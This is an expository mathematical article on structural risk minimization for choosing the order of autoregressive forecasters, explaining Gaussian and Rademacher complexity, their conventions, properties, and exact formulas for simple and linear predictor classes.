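# Gaussian complexity and structural risk minimization: measuring a model class and choosing the order of a predictor

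## The problem: choosing how complex a predictor should be

Statistical learning theory studies how well a predictor fitted to past data will do on new data. One of its longstanding problems is model selection, which means deciding how many inputs or adjustable parameters a predictor should have. A predictor misses useful patterns if it has too few and fits chance patterns in the sample if it has too many. Structural risk minimization, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s, addresses this by adding a penalty to each candidate's error on the data. The penalty depends on the size of the set of functions the candidate came from. Gaussian complexity, which came into use around 2000, measures that size by how closely the set can match random noise.

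### A forecaster with an unknown memory

Take a series of numbers recorded at regular intervals, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as the daily change in an interest rate. The task is to predict the next one. A simple forecaster multiplies each of the last $p$ values by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat X_t = \phi_1 X_{t-1} + \phi_2 X_{t-2} + \dots + \phi_p X_{t-p}.$$

The forecaster is based on a model of the series itself, the autoregressive model of order $p$, or AR(p). In this model, each value equals the weighted sum above plus a noise term that has mean zero and finite variance and is independent of everything before it. The idea goes back to the statistician Udny Yule, who in 1927 proposed a model in which each value is a constant plus a combination of the previous two values plus noise, according to the textbook chapter *Autoregressive Models*.

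If $p$ is known, fitting the weights is routine. Each day $t$ from $p+1$ to $n$ supplies one row of inputs, $(X_{t-1}, \dots, X_{t-p})$, and one target, $X_t$. Stack the rows into a matrix $\mathbb{X}$ and the targets into a vector $\mathbb{Y}$. Ordinary least squares then picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, and provided the inverse exists the answer is

$$\hat\phi = (\mathbb{X}^\top \mathbb{X})^{-1}\mathbb{X}^\top \mathbb{Y}.$$

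The formula needs $p$ as an input and gives no help in finding it.

A loss measures the size of a single error, here as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The risk of a predictor $f$, written $R(f)$, is its expected loss on new data from the same source. Computing it requires knowing the probability law of the series. The training error $\hat R_n(f)$ is the average loss on the data used for fitting, so it can be computed from that data alone. A model class is a set of prediction functions from which one is fitted to data. For example, all AR(3) forecasters, one for each choice of three weights, form a class. The model order is the index of a class in a growing sequence of classes, here $p$. Empirical risk minimization is the rule of choosing the predictor in a given class with the smallest training error. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both special cases of this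 rule (Vapnik, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*).

### Why training error falls as the order grows

Choosing the order $p$ by lowest training error fails because, whatever the data, raising $p$ never increases that error. Every AR(3) forecaster is also an AR(4) forecaster whose fourth weight is zero, so the lowest training error in the AR(4) class cannot exceed the lowest in the AR(3) class. In practice it is lower, because the extra past value nearly always has some accidental correlation with the errors that remain. With 100 observations and $p = 50$ there are 50 targets and 50 weights, and least squares will generally reproduce every target exactly, even if the series is pure noise. In *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models*, McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) found that training error shrank as they raised the order on 12,150 daily changes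 in the yield of ten-year US Treasury bonds.

The argument assumes that models of every order predict the same targets. An AR(1) fit starts predicting at the second observation and an AR(10) fit at the eleventh, so if the first ten days contain one very large movement, the two averages are not comparable and may not fall in the expected order. Starting the predictions at the same observation for every order fixes this. Other selection methods are affected too. In *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models*, Ng and Perron (2005) found in simulations that the order chosen by the standard Akaike and Schwarz criteria is sensitive to such choices in finite samples.

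For ordinary regression with fixed inputs, we can calculate exactly how much training error understates the error on fresh outcomes. Suppose the targets are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and an analyst fits $p$ weights to $n$ of them. The expected training error is $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$, and the expected error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$. With 100 targets and ten weights, the expected training error is 10 percent below the noise variance, and the expected error on fresh outcomes is 10 percent above it. Both formulas hold approximately for autoregressions when $n$ is large compared with $p$.

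The bias has the same direction in general. To prove this, let $f^*$ be the predictor in the class with the lowest risk and $\hat f$ the one with the lowest training error.

1. On every sample $\hat R_n(\hat f) \le \hat R_n(f^*)$, because $\hat f$ minimizes training error.
2. Averaged over samples, the right-hand side equals $R(f^*)$, because $f^*$ is a fixed function that does not depend on the data.
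3. By definition $R(f^*) \le R(\hat f)$.

So the fitted predictor's training error is, on average, no higher than its risk. This holds even if the observations are dependent, as long as the series is stationary, meaning that its probability law does not change over time.

### The two costs of a wrong order

Write $R^*$ for the lowest risk that any predictor at all could reach. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, split the distance between a fitted predictor and this ideal into two parts:

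$$R(\hat f) - R^* = \Big[R(\hat f) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal F_p} R(f)\Big] + \Big[\inf_{f \in \mathcal F_p} R(f) - R^*\Big].$$

The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the weights must be found from limited, noisy data. The second is the approximation error, which arises because the search is confined to the class $\mathcal F_p$. Bousquet adds in the lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory* that only the estimation error is random. The approximation error is a fixed property of the class and the source, and it would remain even with infinitely many observations.

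Suppose a series follows an AR(2) model with noise variance 1 and a second weight of 0.1. The best AR(2) forecaster has risk 1. The best AR(1) forecaster has risk $1/(1 - 0.1^2)$, about 1.010, so leaving out the second value raises the risk by about 0.01. Estimating one more weight adds roughly $1/n$ to the risk, which is 0.033 with 30 observations and 0.001 with 1,000. The AR(1) forecaster will therefore tend to predict better with 30 observations, even though the series is AR(2), and worse with 1,000. A rule for choosing $p$ has to take into account both the sample size and the true process.

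Real series may have no finite order. Ron Meir's 2000 analysis of time-series prediction allowed for this by adding a third part to the error, the loss from approximating a process with infinite memory by a predictor with finite memory. For choosing $p$, this part behaves like approximation error because it shrinks as the predictor's memory lengthens.

### What a confidence bound on risk covers

Since nobody can compute the risk, learning theory looks for an upper limit that holds with high probability. The typical result has this form: with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

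$$R(\hat f) \le \hat R_n(\hat f) + \text{margin}(\text{size of the class},\, n,\, \delta).$$

The margin is wider for a larger class, a smaller sample, or a higher confidence level (a smaller $\delta$).

The margin must depend on the size of the class because the data are used to choose the predictor. For a single function fixed in advance, the average loss on the sample approaches the risk by the law of large numbers. But suppose 1,000 people each guess by coin toss whether a price will rise or fall on each of ten days. Each has a long-run error rate of one half, yet the chance that at least one of them gets all ten days right is about 62 percent, and empirical risk minimization would select that person. A useful margin must therefore hold for all members of the class at once. Vapnik shows that uniform convergence of training error to risk over the whole class is both necessary and sufficient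 for empirical risk minimization to reach the best risk in the class as data accumulate.

Risk is an average, so a bound on risk does not limit the size of any single error. McDonald and colleagues obtain a bound of 0.0079 for their interest-rate forecaster, with losses cut off at 0.05, and mistakenly say this means that, with 95 percent probability, the squared error of the forecaster's mistakes will be no larger than 0.0079. But an average loss of 0.0079 is compatible with a loss of 0.05 on nearly one day in six and no loss on the others.

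The probability is over the draw of the sample, so across many samples the inequality fails in at most a fraction $\delta$ of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, stresses that this guarantee, made before the data arrive, does not by itself entail that the predictor chosen from a particular sample probably has low risk. That conclusion takes a further step. One option, in the spirit of the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to reason that either the bound holds or something exceptional has happened, and to dismiss the second possibility. Another, after Jerzy Neyman, is to treat relying on the bound as a policy that is wrong at most a fraction $\delta$ of the time. Sterkenburg and most of the field accept that guarantees of this kind can justify a method.

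A bound can also be true but useless. For example, if the loss can never exceed 0.05, we already know it is below 0.08, so a bound of 0.08 adds no information.

### Measuring the size of a class

Structural risk minimization uses a bound of this kind to choose the order. It fits one predictor in each of a sequence of increasingly large classes and keeps the one with the smallest sum of training error and margin. As the classes grow, the training error falls and the margin rises, so the chosen order balances the two.

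The choice of complexity then depends on how one measures the size of a class. The older measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. It is defined first for classifiers, functions that sort inputs into two groups. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points with two labels, some member of the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter, or infinity if there is no largest. Linear rules in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d + 1$. For real-valued functions, Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, turns each function into a family of classifiers, one for each threshold its output might exceed. Linear functions of $d$ inputs plus a constant also have VC dimension $d + 1$. The number of parameters is not always a good guide to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg repeats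 Vapnik's example of the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one adjustable parameter and infinite VC dimension.

The VC dimension is distribution-free. It depends on the class alone, so a margin computed from it holds for every possible source of data, and the price is a wide margin. In his earlier paper Vapnik gives the margin for a class of VC dimension $h$ and $n$ independent examples as

$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln\delta}{n}}.$$

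For a linear rule with ten inputs, 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 0.27. A classifier that got 20 percent of its training examples wrong would be guaranteed an error rate of at most 47 percent, barely better than tossing a coin.

Researchers dissatisfied with such numbers developed measures computed from the data. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher penalties and structural risk minimization*, argued that the usual VC penalties are often much larger than the ideal one, the expected largest gap between training error and risk over the class. The VC bound has to cover every distribution, its constants are not the best possible, and for some classes, including certain neural networks, only an upper limit on the VC dimension is available. Koltchinskii proposed attaching a random plus or minus sign to each observation and measuring how strongly the best member of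 the class can correlate with the signs. For classifiers, this amounts to empirical risk minimization on a sample with randomly reassigned labels. If a class can still separate the examples well, it is too large for its training error to mean much.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) generalized these ideas in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. They proved risk bounds for a wide range of losses, using either random signs (Rademacher complexity) or normally distributed noise (Gaussian complexity). They showed that these bounds are never much worse than the VC bounds and can be considerably better, because they measure the class on the observed inputs.

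All of this assumed independent observations, but the observations in a time series depend on one another. Bin Yu extended VC bounds to dependent data in 1994, and Meir did the same for bounds based on the number of functions needed to cover a class to a given accuracy. *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) gave the first Rademacher bounds for stationary series whose distant past and future are nearly independent. Two years later, McDonald and colleagues built on that result, using Gaussian instead of Rademacher complexity, to bound the risk of autoregressive forecasters. They knew of no earlier predictive risk bound for any standard time-series model.

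*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses Rademacher complexity and the same kind of fading dependence to study networks trained on a single time series. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) gives performance bounds for empirical risk minimization in forecasting that hold at any sample length. Comparable results often require a "sufficiently large" sample without specifying how large.

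## What Gaussian complexity measures

Gaussian complexity measures how well a class of predictors can match random noise. To compute it, one replaces the targets with noise, finds the predictor in the class whose outputs align best with that noise, and averages the alignment over many draws.

### The definition

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the observed inputs. For an autoregressive forecaster each $x_i$ is a row of the last $p$ values, and $n$ is the number of rows. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions $f$ that turn an input into a numerical prediction $f(x)$, and let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Bartlett and Mendelson define the empirical Gaussian complexity of the class as

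$$\hat G_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_g\left[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\left|\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i f(x_i)\right|\,\right].$$

The sum adds the products of each prediction and the noise at the same observation. It is large when the predictions tend to have the same sign as the noise and to be large in magnitude where the noise is. The supremum, sup, is the largest value over the class, or the least upper bound if no member attains a largest value. $\mathbb E_g$ is the average over the noise with the inputs held fixed.

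Suppose there are four observations and a single draw of the noise gives 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If the class consists of the constant predictors between −1 and 1, the best choice is the constant 1, and the score is $\frac{2}{4} \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If the class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the best choice outputs 1 where the noise is positive and −1 where it is negative, and the score is $\frac{2}{4} \times 2.9 = 1.45$. The complexity of a class is the average of its best score over all possible draws.

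The expected Gaussian complexity, $G_n(\mathcal F)$, is the average of $\hat G_n(\mathcal F)$ over samples of inputs. It depends on the unknown distribution of the inputs, while the empirical version depends only on the data. For independent inputs and predictions between −1 and 1, the two are usually close. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that when random signs replace the normal noise, the chance that they differ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}$, and they note that a similar result holds for normal noise. With 1,000 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the bound for random signs is about 1.3 percent.

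### Two extremes that fix the scale

A complexity of 0.3 means little without something to compare it with. Take first the constant predictors between −1 and 1. For any noise, the best constant is 1 or −1, and the score is $\frac{2}{n}|g_1 + \dots + g_n|$. The sum of $n$ standard normal draws is normal with variance $n$, and the average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. Therefore

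$$\hat G_n(\text{constants}) = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

which is about 0.16 for $n = 100$ and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 is at the other extreme. If the inputs are all different, some function in the class equals the sign of the noise at every observation, and the score is $\frac{2}{n}\sum|g_i|$. Its average is $2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 1.60, at any sample size, so the class fits noise as well with 10,000 observations as with 100. No class with predictions in this range can have a higher complexity, because no predictor can score higher than one that matches every sign with a value of 1 or −1.

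### Conventions in the literature

Authors scale the sum differently. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) uses a factor of $1/n$. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, use $1/\sqrt n$, so that for most of the classes they consider the value does not change with the sample size. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, uses no factor. For a given $n$, these versions differ only by a constant multiple, so one multiplication converts any of them to the $2/n$ scale used here.

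| Factor in front of the sum | Value for constants in [−1, 1], $n = 100$ | To get the $2/n$ version, multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| $2/n$ | 0.160 | 1 |
| $1/n$ | 0.080 | 2 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.798 | $2/\sqrt n$ |
| none | 7.98 | $2/n$ |

The 2 in Bartlett and Mendelson's definition comes from the proof of their risk bound, which compares the sample with a second, hypothetical one, so the noise term appears twice. An analyst who puts a complexity defined with $1/n$ into a risk bound written for $2/n$ will halve the penalty, and may then choose too high an order.

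The other difference concerns the absolute value bars. Many authors leave them out, which gives the signed version,

$$\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F) = \frac{2}{n}\;\mathbb E_g\Big[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\big(g_1 f(x_1) + \dots + g_n f(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

According to *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation* (2015), the 2002 definition of the complexity measure with random signs included the absolute value, but a 2005 paper by Bartlett and co-workers on a localized form of the measure omitted it. For the Gaussian measure, Vershynin calls the version without the absolute value Gaussian width and the version with it Gaussian complexity.

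The two are equal for any class that contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. Autoregressive forecasters whose weights are limited only in size form such a class, because reversing the sign of every weight gives another member. In general the signed version is the smaller. To bound the difference, pick any member $f_0$ and write each predictor as $f_0$ plus a remainder. The remainders contribute at most twice the signed version to the absolute one, and $f_0$ contributes the average size of a single normal variable. So if the predictions of $f_0$ lie between −1 and 1,

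$$\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F) \;\le\; \hat G_n(\mathcal F) \;\le\; 2\,\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F) + \frac{1.6}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the class contains the zero function, we can take that as $f_0$ and the last term disappears.

### Elementary properties

If every member of $\mathcal F$ also belongs to $\mathcal H$, then $\hat G_n(\mathcal F) \le \hat G_n(\mathcal H)$, because adding functions to a class cannot lower the maximum over it. Under the same limit on the size of the weights, each autoregressive class contains the classes of lower order, so the complexity on the same rows never falls as the order rises.

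Multiplying every predictor by a number $c$ multiplies the complexity by $|c|$, because the factor comes out of the sum. Gaussian complexity is therefore in the same units as the predictions, and a class of interest-rate forecasts has a complexity 100 times as large in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) as in percentage points. A linear forecaster without an intercept doubles its predictions when its inputs double, so a class of these forecasters has twice the complexity in a period when all the daily movements are twice as large, although its VC dimension is the same.

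A linear class with no limit on its weights has infinite complexity, because multiplying a forecaster's weights by any positive factor multiplies its score by the same factor. Vershynin states that, in general, the complexity is finite exactly when the set of possible predictions on the observed inputs is bounded. Using Gaussian complexity for autoregressions therefore requires some limit on the weights.

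Taking the convex hull of a class does not change its Gaussian complexity. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the class's members, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For fixed noise, the sum $\sum g_i f(x_i)$ is linear in the predictions, so the score of a weighted average of predictors is the same weighted average of their scores, which cannot exceed the largest of them. For example, the class containing only the constants −1 and 1 has complexity 0.16 at $n = 100$, as does the class of all constants from −1 to 1. Bartlett and Mendelson apply this result to voting methods, which combine many simple classifiers, because it means that only the simple classifiers need to be searched.

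The signed and absolute versions part ways when we add a fixed function $h$ to every predictor in the class, for instance a baseline forecast of 5 percent. Inside the supremum this adds $\frac{2}{n}\sum g_i h(x_i)$, which is the same for every $f$. Its average over the noise is zero, so the signed version does not change. With the bars the extra term can count in either direction, and the absolute version can rise by as much as

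$$\frac{2}{n}\,\mathbb E\left|\sum_{i=1}^n g_i h(x_i)\right| = \frac{2}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i)^2\right)^{1/2} \le \frac{1.6}{\sqrt n}\,\max_x|h(x)|.$$

A class whose only member is the constant 5 has signed complexity 0 and absolute complexity 0.80 at $n = 100$. The signed version is arguably more sensible here, since a class with one member cannot overfit. Bartlett and Mendelson give the corresponding upper bound for random signs as $\max|h|/\sqrt n$, but on their $2/n$ scale it should be $2\max|h|/\sqrt n$.

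If the added function can vary, the complexity rises. Suppose a new class consists of all sums $f + h$ with $f$ from one class and $h$ from another. In the signed version, the best choice of $f$ does not depend on the choice of $h$, so the new class's complexity is exactly the sum of the two. For example, giving a forecaster an intercept anywhere between −1 and 1 adds 0.16 to its signed complexity at 100 observations.

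### The width of a set of predictions

The predictions of $f$ on the observed inputs form a vector, $v_f = (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$. The vectors for all the functions in the class form a set $T$ of points in $n$-dimensional space. Two functions that agree on every observed input give the same point, however much they differ elsewhere.

The width of $T$ in a given direction is the distance between two parallel walls, perpendicular to that direction, that just enclose the set. The noise vector $(g_1, \dots, g_n)$ points in a uniformly random direction, and its length is close to $\sqrt n$. It follows that

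$$\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F) \approx \frac{\text{average width of } T \text{ over random directions}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 observations, the constant predictors form a line segment from $(-1, \dots, -1)$ to $(1, \dots, 1)$, which is 20 units long. A random direction in 100 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed line, so the average width of the segment is only about 1.6. The functions with values between −1 and 1 form a cube with side 2. The segment is one of the cube's longest diagonals, so both sets have diameter 20, but the cube's average width is about 16. Dividing the average widths by $\sqrt{100}$ gives the 0.16 and 1.60 found above.

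The number of parameters in a class does not determine this width. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one adjustable parameter. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the only integer combination of them that equals zero is the one whose coefficients are all zero. A theorem of Leopold Kronecker then implies that some $\alpha$ brings the predictions $\sin(\alpha x_1), \dots, \sin(\alpha x_n)$ as close as we like to any point in the cube $[-1, 1]^n$, so the complexity is 1.60 at every sample size.

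A class with many parameters can still have limited complexity. One example is the class of all weighted sums of 1,000 fixed predictors, where the predictors take values between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. This class has 1,000 parameters, but by the convex hull argument its complexity equals that of the 1,000 predictors themselves, which is at most 0.25 on 1,000 observations. Without the limit on the weights, weighted sums of the same predictors could generally reproduce any targets on those observations exactly.

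Vershynin turns the idea into a substitute for the count of dimensions. The effective dimension of $T$ is

$$d(T) = \frac{\mathbb E\left[\sup_{u, v \in T}\left(\sum_i g_i (u_i - v_i)\right)^2\right]}{\text{diameter}(T)^2},$$

and it never exceeds the ordinary dimension. For the segment it is 1, and for the cube in 100 dimensions it is about 64. If we thicken the segment by 0.01 in every coordinate, its ordinary dimension jumps from 1 to 100, while its effective dimension rises from 1 to about 1.1. This stability suits the problem of overfitting, because a hundred extra parameters that can barely move the predictions can barely fit any noise.

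### Comparison with Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity, $\hat R_n(\mathcal F)$, is defined the same way, but with independent random signs $\sigma_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, in place of the normal draws. For many classes the two complexities are nearly equal. For example, at $n = 100$ the class of constant functions with values between −1 and 1 has Rademacher complexity 0.159 and Gaussian complexity 0.160.

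Rademacher complexity is never more than $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times Gaussian complexity. The proof is short.

1. A standard normal draw has the same law as a random sign times an independent size, so write $g_i = \sigma_i |g_i|$.
2. Hold the signs fixed and average over the sizes. The average of a supremum is at least the supremum of the averages, because a predictor chosen separately for each draw does at least as well as one chosen once for all draws.
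3. The average size of a normal draw is $\mathbb E|g_i| = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

$$\hat G_n(\mathcal F) \ge \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f}\left|\frac{2}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\, f(x_i)\right|\right] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\hat R_n(\mathcal F).$$

The constant cannot be improved. The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 attains it, with Rademacher complexity 2 and Gaussian complexity $2\sqrt{2/\pi}$.

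The reverse inequality needs a factor that grows with the sample. Hold the sizes $|g_i|$ fixed and regard the average over the signs as a function of those sizes. This function is convex, so over all sizes up to some limit $a$ it is largest when every size equals $a$, and there it is $a$ times the Rademacher complexity. Taking $a$ to be the largest of the $|g_i|$ and averaging gives

$$\hat G_n(\mathcal F) \le \mathbb E\left[\max_{i \le n}|g_i|\right]\hat R_n(\mathcal F) \le \sqrt{2\ln(2n)}\;\hat R_n(\mathcal F).$$

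Bartlett and Mendelson quote a looser version, with a constant times $\ln n$ in place of the square root. For the 12,150 interest-rate changes that McDonald and colleagues studied, the square-root factor is at most about 4.5.

A simple class shows that the logarithm cannot be dropped. Take $n$ functions, where the $j$-th equals 1 at the input $x_j$ and 0 at all the others. With random signs, every function's correlation with the noise is exactly $2/n$ in absolute value, so the Rademacher complexity is $2/n$. With normal noise, the largest correlation comes from the function that equals 1 where the draw is largest in absolute value, so the Gaussian complexity is $\frac{2}{n}\,\mathbb E[\max|g_i|]$. At $n = 100$ the average maximum is about 2.75, so the Rademacher complexity is 0.020 and the Gaussian complexity is 0.055. At a million observations the ratio is about 5, and it grows without limit,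 though very slowly. The complexities differ because random signs all have the same size, while a long run of normal draws nearly always contains a few large ones.

### Which of the two is handier

Rademacher complexity is the natural choice for stating a risk bound because the proof produces random signs, and replacing them with normal noise loosens the bound by up to 25 percent, or by more for classes like the one just described. Random signs also suit classification, where they act as random labels.

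Gaussian complexity is easier to calculate with than Rademacher complexity. Rotating the set of predictions does not change it, because normal noise is distributed the same way in every direction. For example, at $n = 100$, suppose one class contains the vector $(1, \dots, 1)$ and its negative, and another contains $(10, 0, \dots, 0)$ and its negative. All four vectors have length 10, so both classes have Gaussian complexity 0.16, but the Rademacher complexity is 0.159 for the first class and 0.2 for the second. The exact formulas for linear predictors with weights of limited length rely on this rotational symmetry.

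Normal noise also lets us compare two classes whose members can be paired. If any two prediction vectors in the first class are no further apart than their partners in the second, then the signed Gaussian complexity of the first class is no larger than that of the second. This is the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which Vershynin proves. Bartlett and Mendelson use a result of this type to bound the complexity of predictors built from several simpler ones. Xu and Tewari choose Gaussian complexity for a similar reason. They study models in which several tasks share one learned representation of the inputs, and their proofs need a theorem that splits the complexity of the whole into the complexity of its parts. They state that this theorem holds only for the Gaussian version.

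*Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses Gaussian complexity to bound the Rademacher complexity of a class built from several linear functions. The proof starts with Gaussian complexity, which is easier to bound when functions are combined, and then multiplies the result by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ to get the Rademacher bound.

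## Classes whose Gaussian complexity has an exact formula

For most classes, neither the best score for a fixed draw of the noise nor its average over all draws has a closed form. The best score is easy to find in two cases. If the class consists of linear predictors with bounded weights, the best score is a norm (a measure of length) of a random vector. If the prediction vectors fill a shape with corners, such as a triangle, the best score occurs at a corner because the score is linear in the predictions. The complexity then depends on the average norm of a normal vector in the first case and the average maximum of a few normal variables in the second, and some of these averages have exact formulas.

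The formulas below use the $2/n$ scale, and the numerical examples use $n = 100$ unless otherwise noted. The signed and absolute versions have the same formula when a class contains the negative of each of its members.

### One coefficient

Take the predictors $f(x) = \phi x$, with a single input $x$ and a coefficient $\phi$ between −1 and 1. For a given draw of the noise, the score is $\frac{2}{n}|\phi|\,|\sum g_i x_i|$, which is largest at $\phi = \pm 1$. The sum $\sum g_i x_i$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sum x_i^2$, and the average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Therefore

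$$\hat G_n = \frac{2}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

If the input has root-mean-square size $s$, the complexity is $1.60\,s/\sqrt n$. For 1,000 daily changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.05 percentage points, it is 0.0025 percentage points. The constant predictors are the special case in which every $x_i$ is 1, so $s = 1$ and the formula gives 0.16 for 100 observations, as found earlier. If the coefficient can lie anywhere between $-B$ and $B$, the complexity is $B$ times as large.

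The formula also covers stationary AR(1) forecasters, whose coefficients lie strictly between −1 and 1, because excluding the endpoints does not change the supremum.

### Two functions

Suppose an analyst has only two candidate predictors, with prediction vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the sums of noise times prediction for each, and let $D_{12}$ be the distance between the two vectors. The larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the gap between them:

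$$\max(V_1, V_2) = \tfrac12(V_1 + V_2) + \tfrac12|V_1 - V_2|.$$

The midpoint averages zero. The gap $V_1 - V_2$ is normal with standard deviation $D_{12}$, so half its average absolute value is $D_{12}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The signed complexity is

$$\hat G_n^{\,s} = \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{D_{12}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.80\, D_{12}}{n}.$$

The two predictors affect the complexity only through how much their forecasts differ. The complexity is 0.04 if the forecasts differ by 0.5 on a typical day, and zero if they always agree, because choosing between identical predictors cannot cause overfitting.

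The absolute version also has an exact formula. For any two numbers, $\max(|a|, |b|)$ equals half of $|a+b| + |a-b|$, and both of these terms are absolute values of normal variables here. This gives

$$\hat G_n = \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{\|v_1 + v_2\| + \|v_1 - v_2\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For the class containing the constants 0 and 1, the signed complexity is 0.080 and the absolute complexity is 0.160. The absolute complexity is larger because taking the absolute value has the same effect as adding the constant −1 to the class.

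### Three functions

With three candidates, let $a \ge b \ge c$ be the sorted values of $V_1, V_2, V_3$. The pairs $(a,b)$, $(a,c)$ and $(b,c)$ have maxima $a$, $a$ and $b$, which sum to twice the overall maximum plus the median.

The median averages zero. Reversing the sign of all the noise leaves its distribution unchanged and turns the median into its negative, so its average must equal minus itself. The average maximum of the three is therefore half the sum of the three average two-way maxima:

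$$\hat G_n^{\,s} = \frac{1}{n\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(D_{12} + D_{13} + D_{23}).$$

Finch (2019), in *Moments of Maximum*, proved the corresponding formula for three normal variables of variance 1 by evaluating four integrals, and suspected that a more elegant proof existed. Sorting the values gives such a proof, which also works when the variances differ.

As a check, the formula gives 0.160 for the constants −1, 0 and 1, whose distances are 10, 10 and 20. This is the same as for −1 and 1 alone, as it should be, because 0 lies between them. Three predictors that always output 1 or −1 and are uncorrelated with one another on the sample are $\sqrt{200}$ apart, and their complexity is 0.169, compared with 0.113 for any two of them. The formula also covers the stationary AR(2) forecasters, because their two weights range over a triangle.

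The sorting argument fails for four functions. Let $A$ be the average of the largest of the four values and $B$ the average of the second largest. By the same symmetry, the third largest and the smallest average $-B$ and $-A$. The six two-way maxima add up to $3A + B$ on average. The four three-way maxima have the same average sum, which leaves one equation for two unknowns. Finch's formula for four variables contains arcsines, the one for five contains arccosines, and the one for six contains functions that require numerical integration.

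### Classes that lie in a plane

The formulas for one, two and three functions are all instances of one rule. Suppose all the prediction vectors of a class lie in a single plane, as those of any linear predictor with two weights do. Draw the tightest convex outline around them and let $P$ be its perimeter. Then

$$\hat G_n^{\,s} = \frac{P}{n\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

1. Only the part of the noise vector that lies in the plane affects the scores. It is a two-dimensional normal vector whose length averages $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ and whose direction is uniformly random and independent of its length.
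2. By a theorem of Augustin Cauchy, the average width of a convex figure over all directions in its plane is $P/\pi$.
3. The average furthest reach of the figure in a random direction is half its average width. Multiplying $P/(2\pi)$ by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ gives the average maximum, $P/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, and the factor $2/n$ completes the formula.

For two functions, the outline is a line segment traversed there and back, so $P = 2D_{12}$. For three, it is a triangle. The same formula works for any number of functions in a plane.

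In more dimensions, the first intrinsic volume takes the place of the perimeter. *Mean width of regular polytopes and expected maxima of correlated Gaussian variables* (Kabluchko, Litvak and Zaporozhets, 2015) uses Vladimir Sudakov's formula, which states that this volume is $\sqrt{2\pi}$ times the average maximum. For a solid with flat faces, the volume depends on the angles between faces as well as the lengths of edges. This is why arcsines appear in the formula for four functions, whose prediction vectors are generally the corners of a tetrahedron.

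### Linear predictors with a limited coefficient norm

Now let the predictor have $d$ features and a weight vector $w$, with $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and the length of $w$ at most $B$. For a fixed draw of the noise, the score is the inner product of $w$ with the vector $\frac{2}{n}\sum g_i x_i$. An inner product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so

$$\sup_{\|w\| \le B} \frac{2}{n}\sum_i g_i\, w \cdot x_i = \frac{2B}{n}\left\|\sum_i g_i x_i\right\|.$$

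Suppose that on the sample each feature has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two features is 0. Then the $d$ coordinates of $\sum g_i x_i$ are independent normal variables with variance $n$. The length of a vector of $d$ independent standard normal variables is a chi variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, $\chi_d$. Hence

$$\hat G_n = \frac{2B}{\sqrt n}\,\mathbb E[\chi_d], \qquad \mathbb E[\chi_d] = \sqrt2\,\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2\right)},$$

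where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The means for 1, 2, 5 and 10 features are 0.80, 1.25, 2.13 and 3.08. With $B = 1$ and 100 observations, the corresponding complexities are 0.16, 0.25, 0.43 and 0.62.

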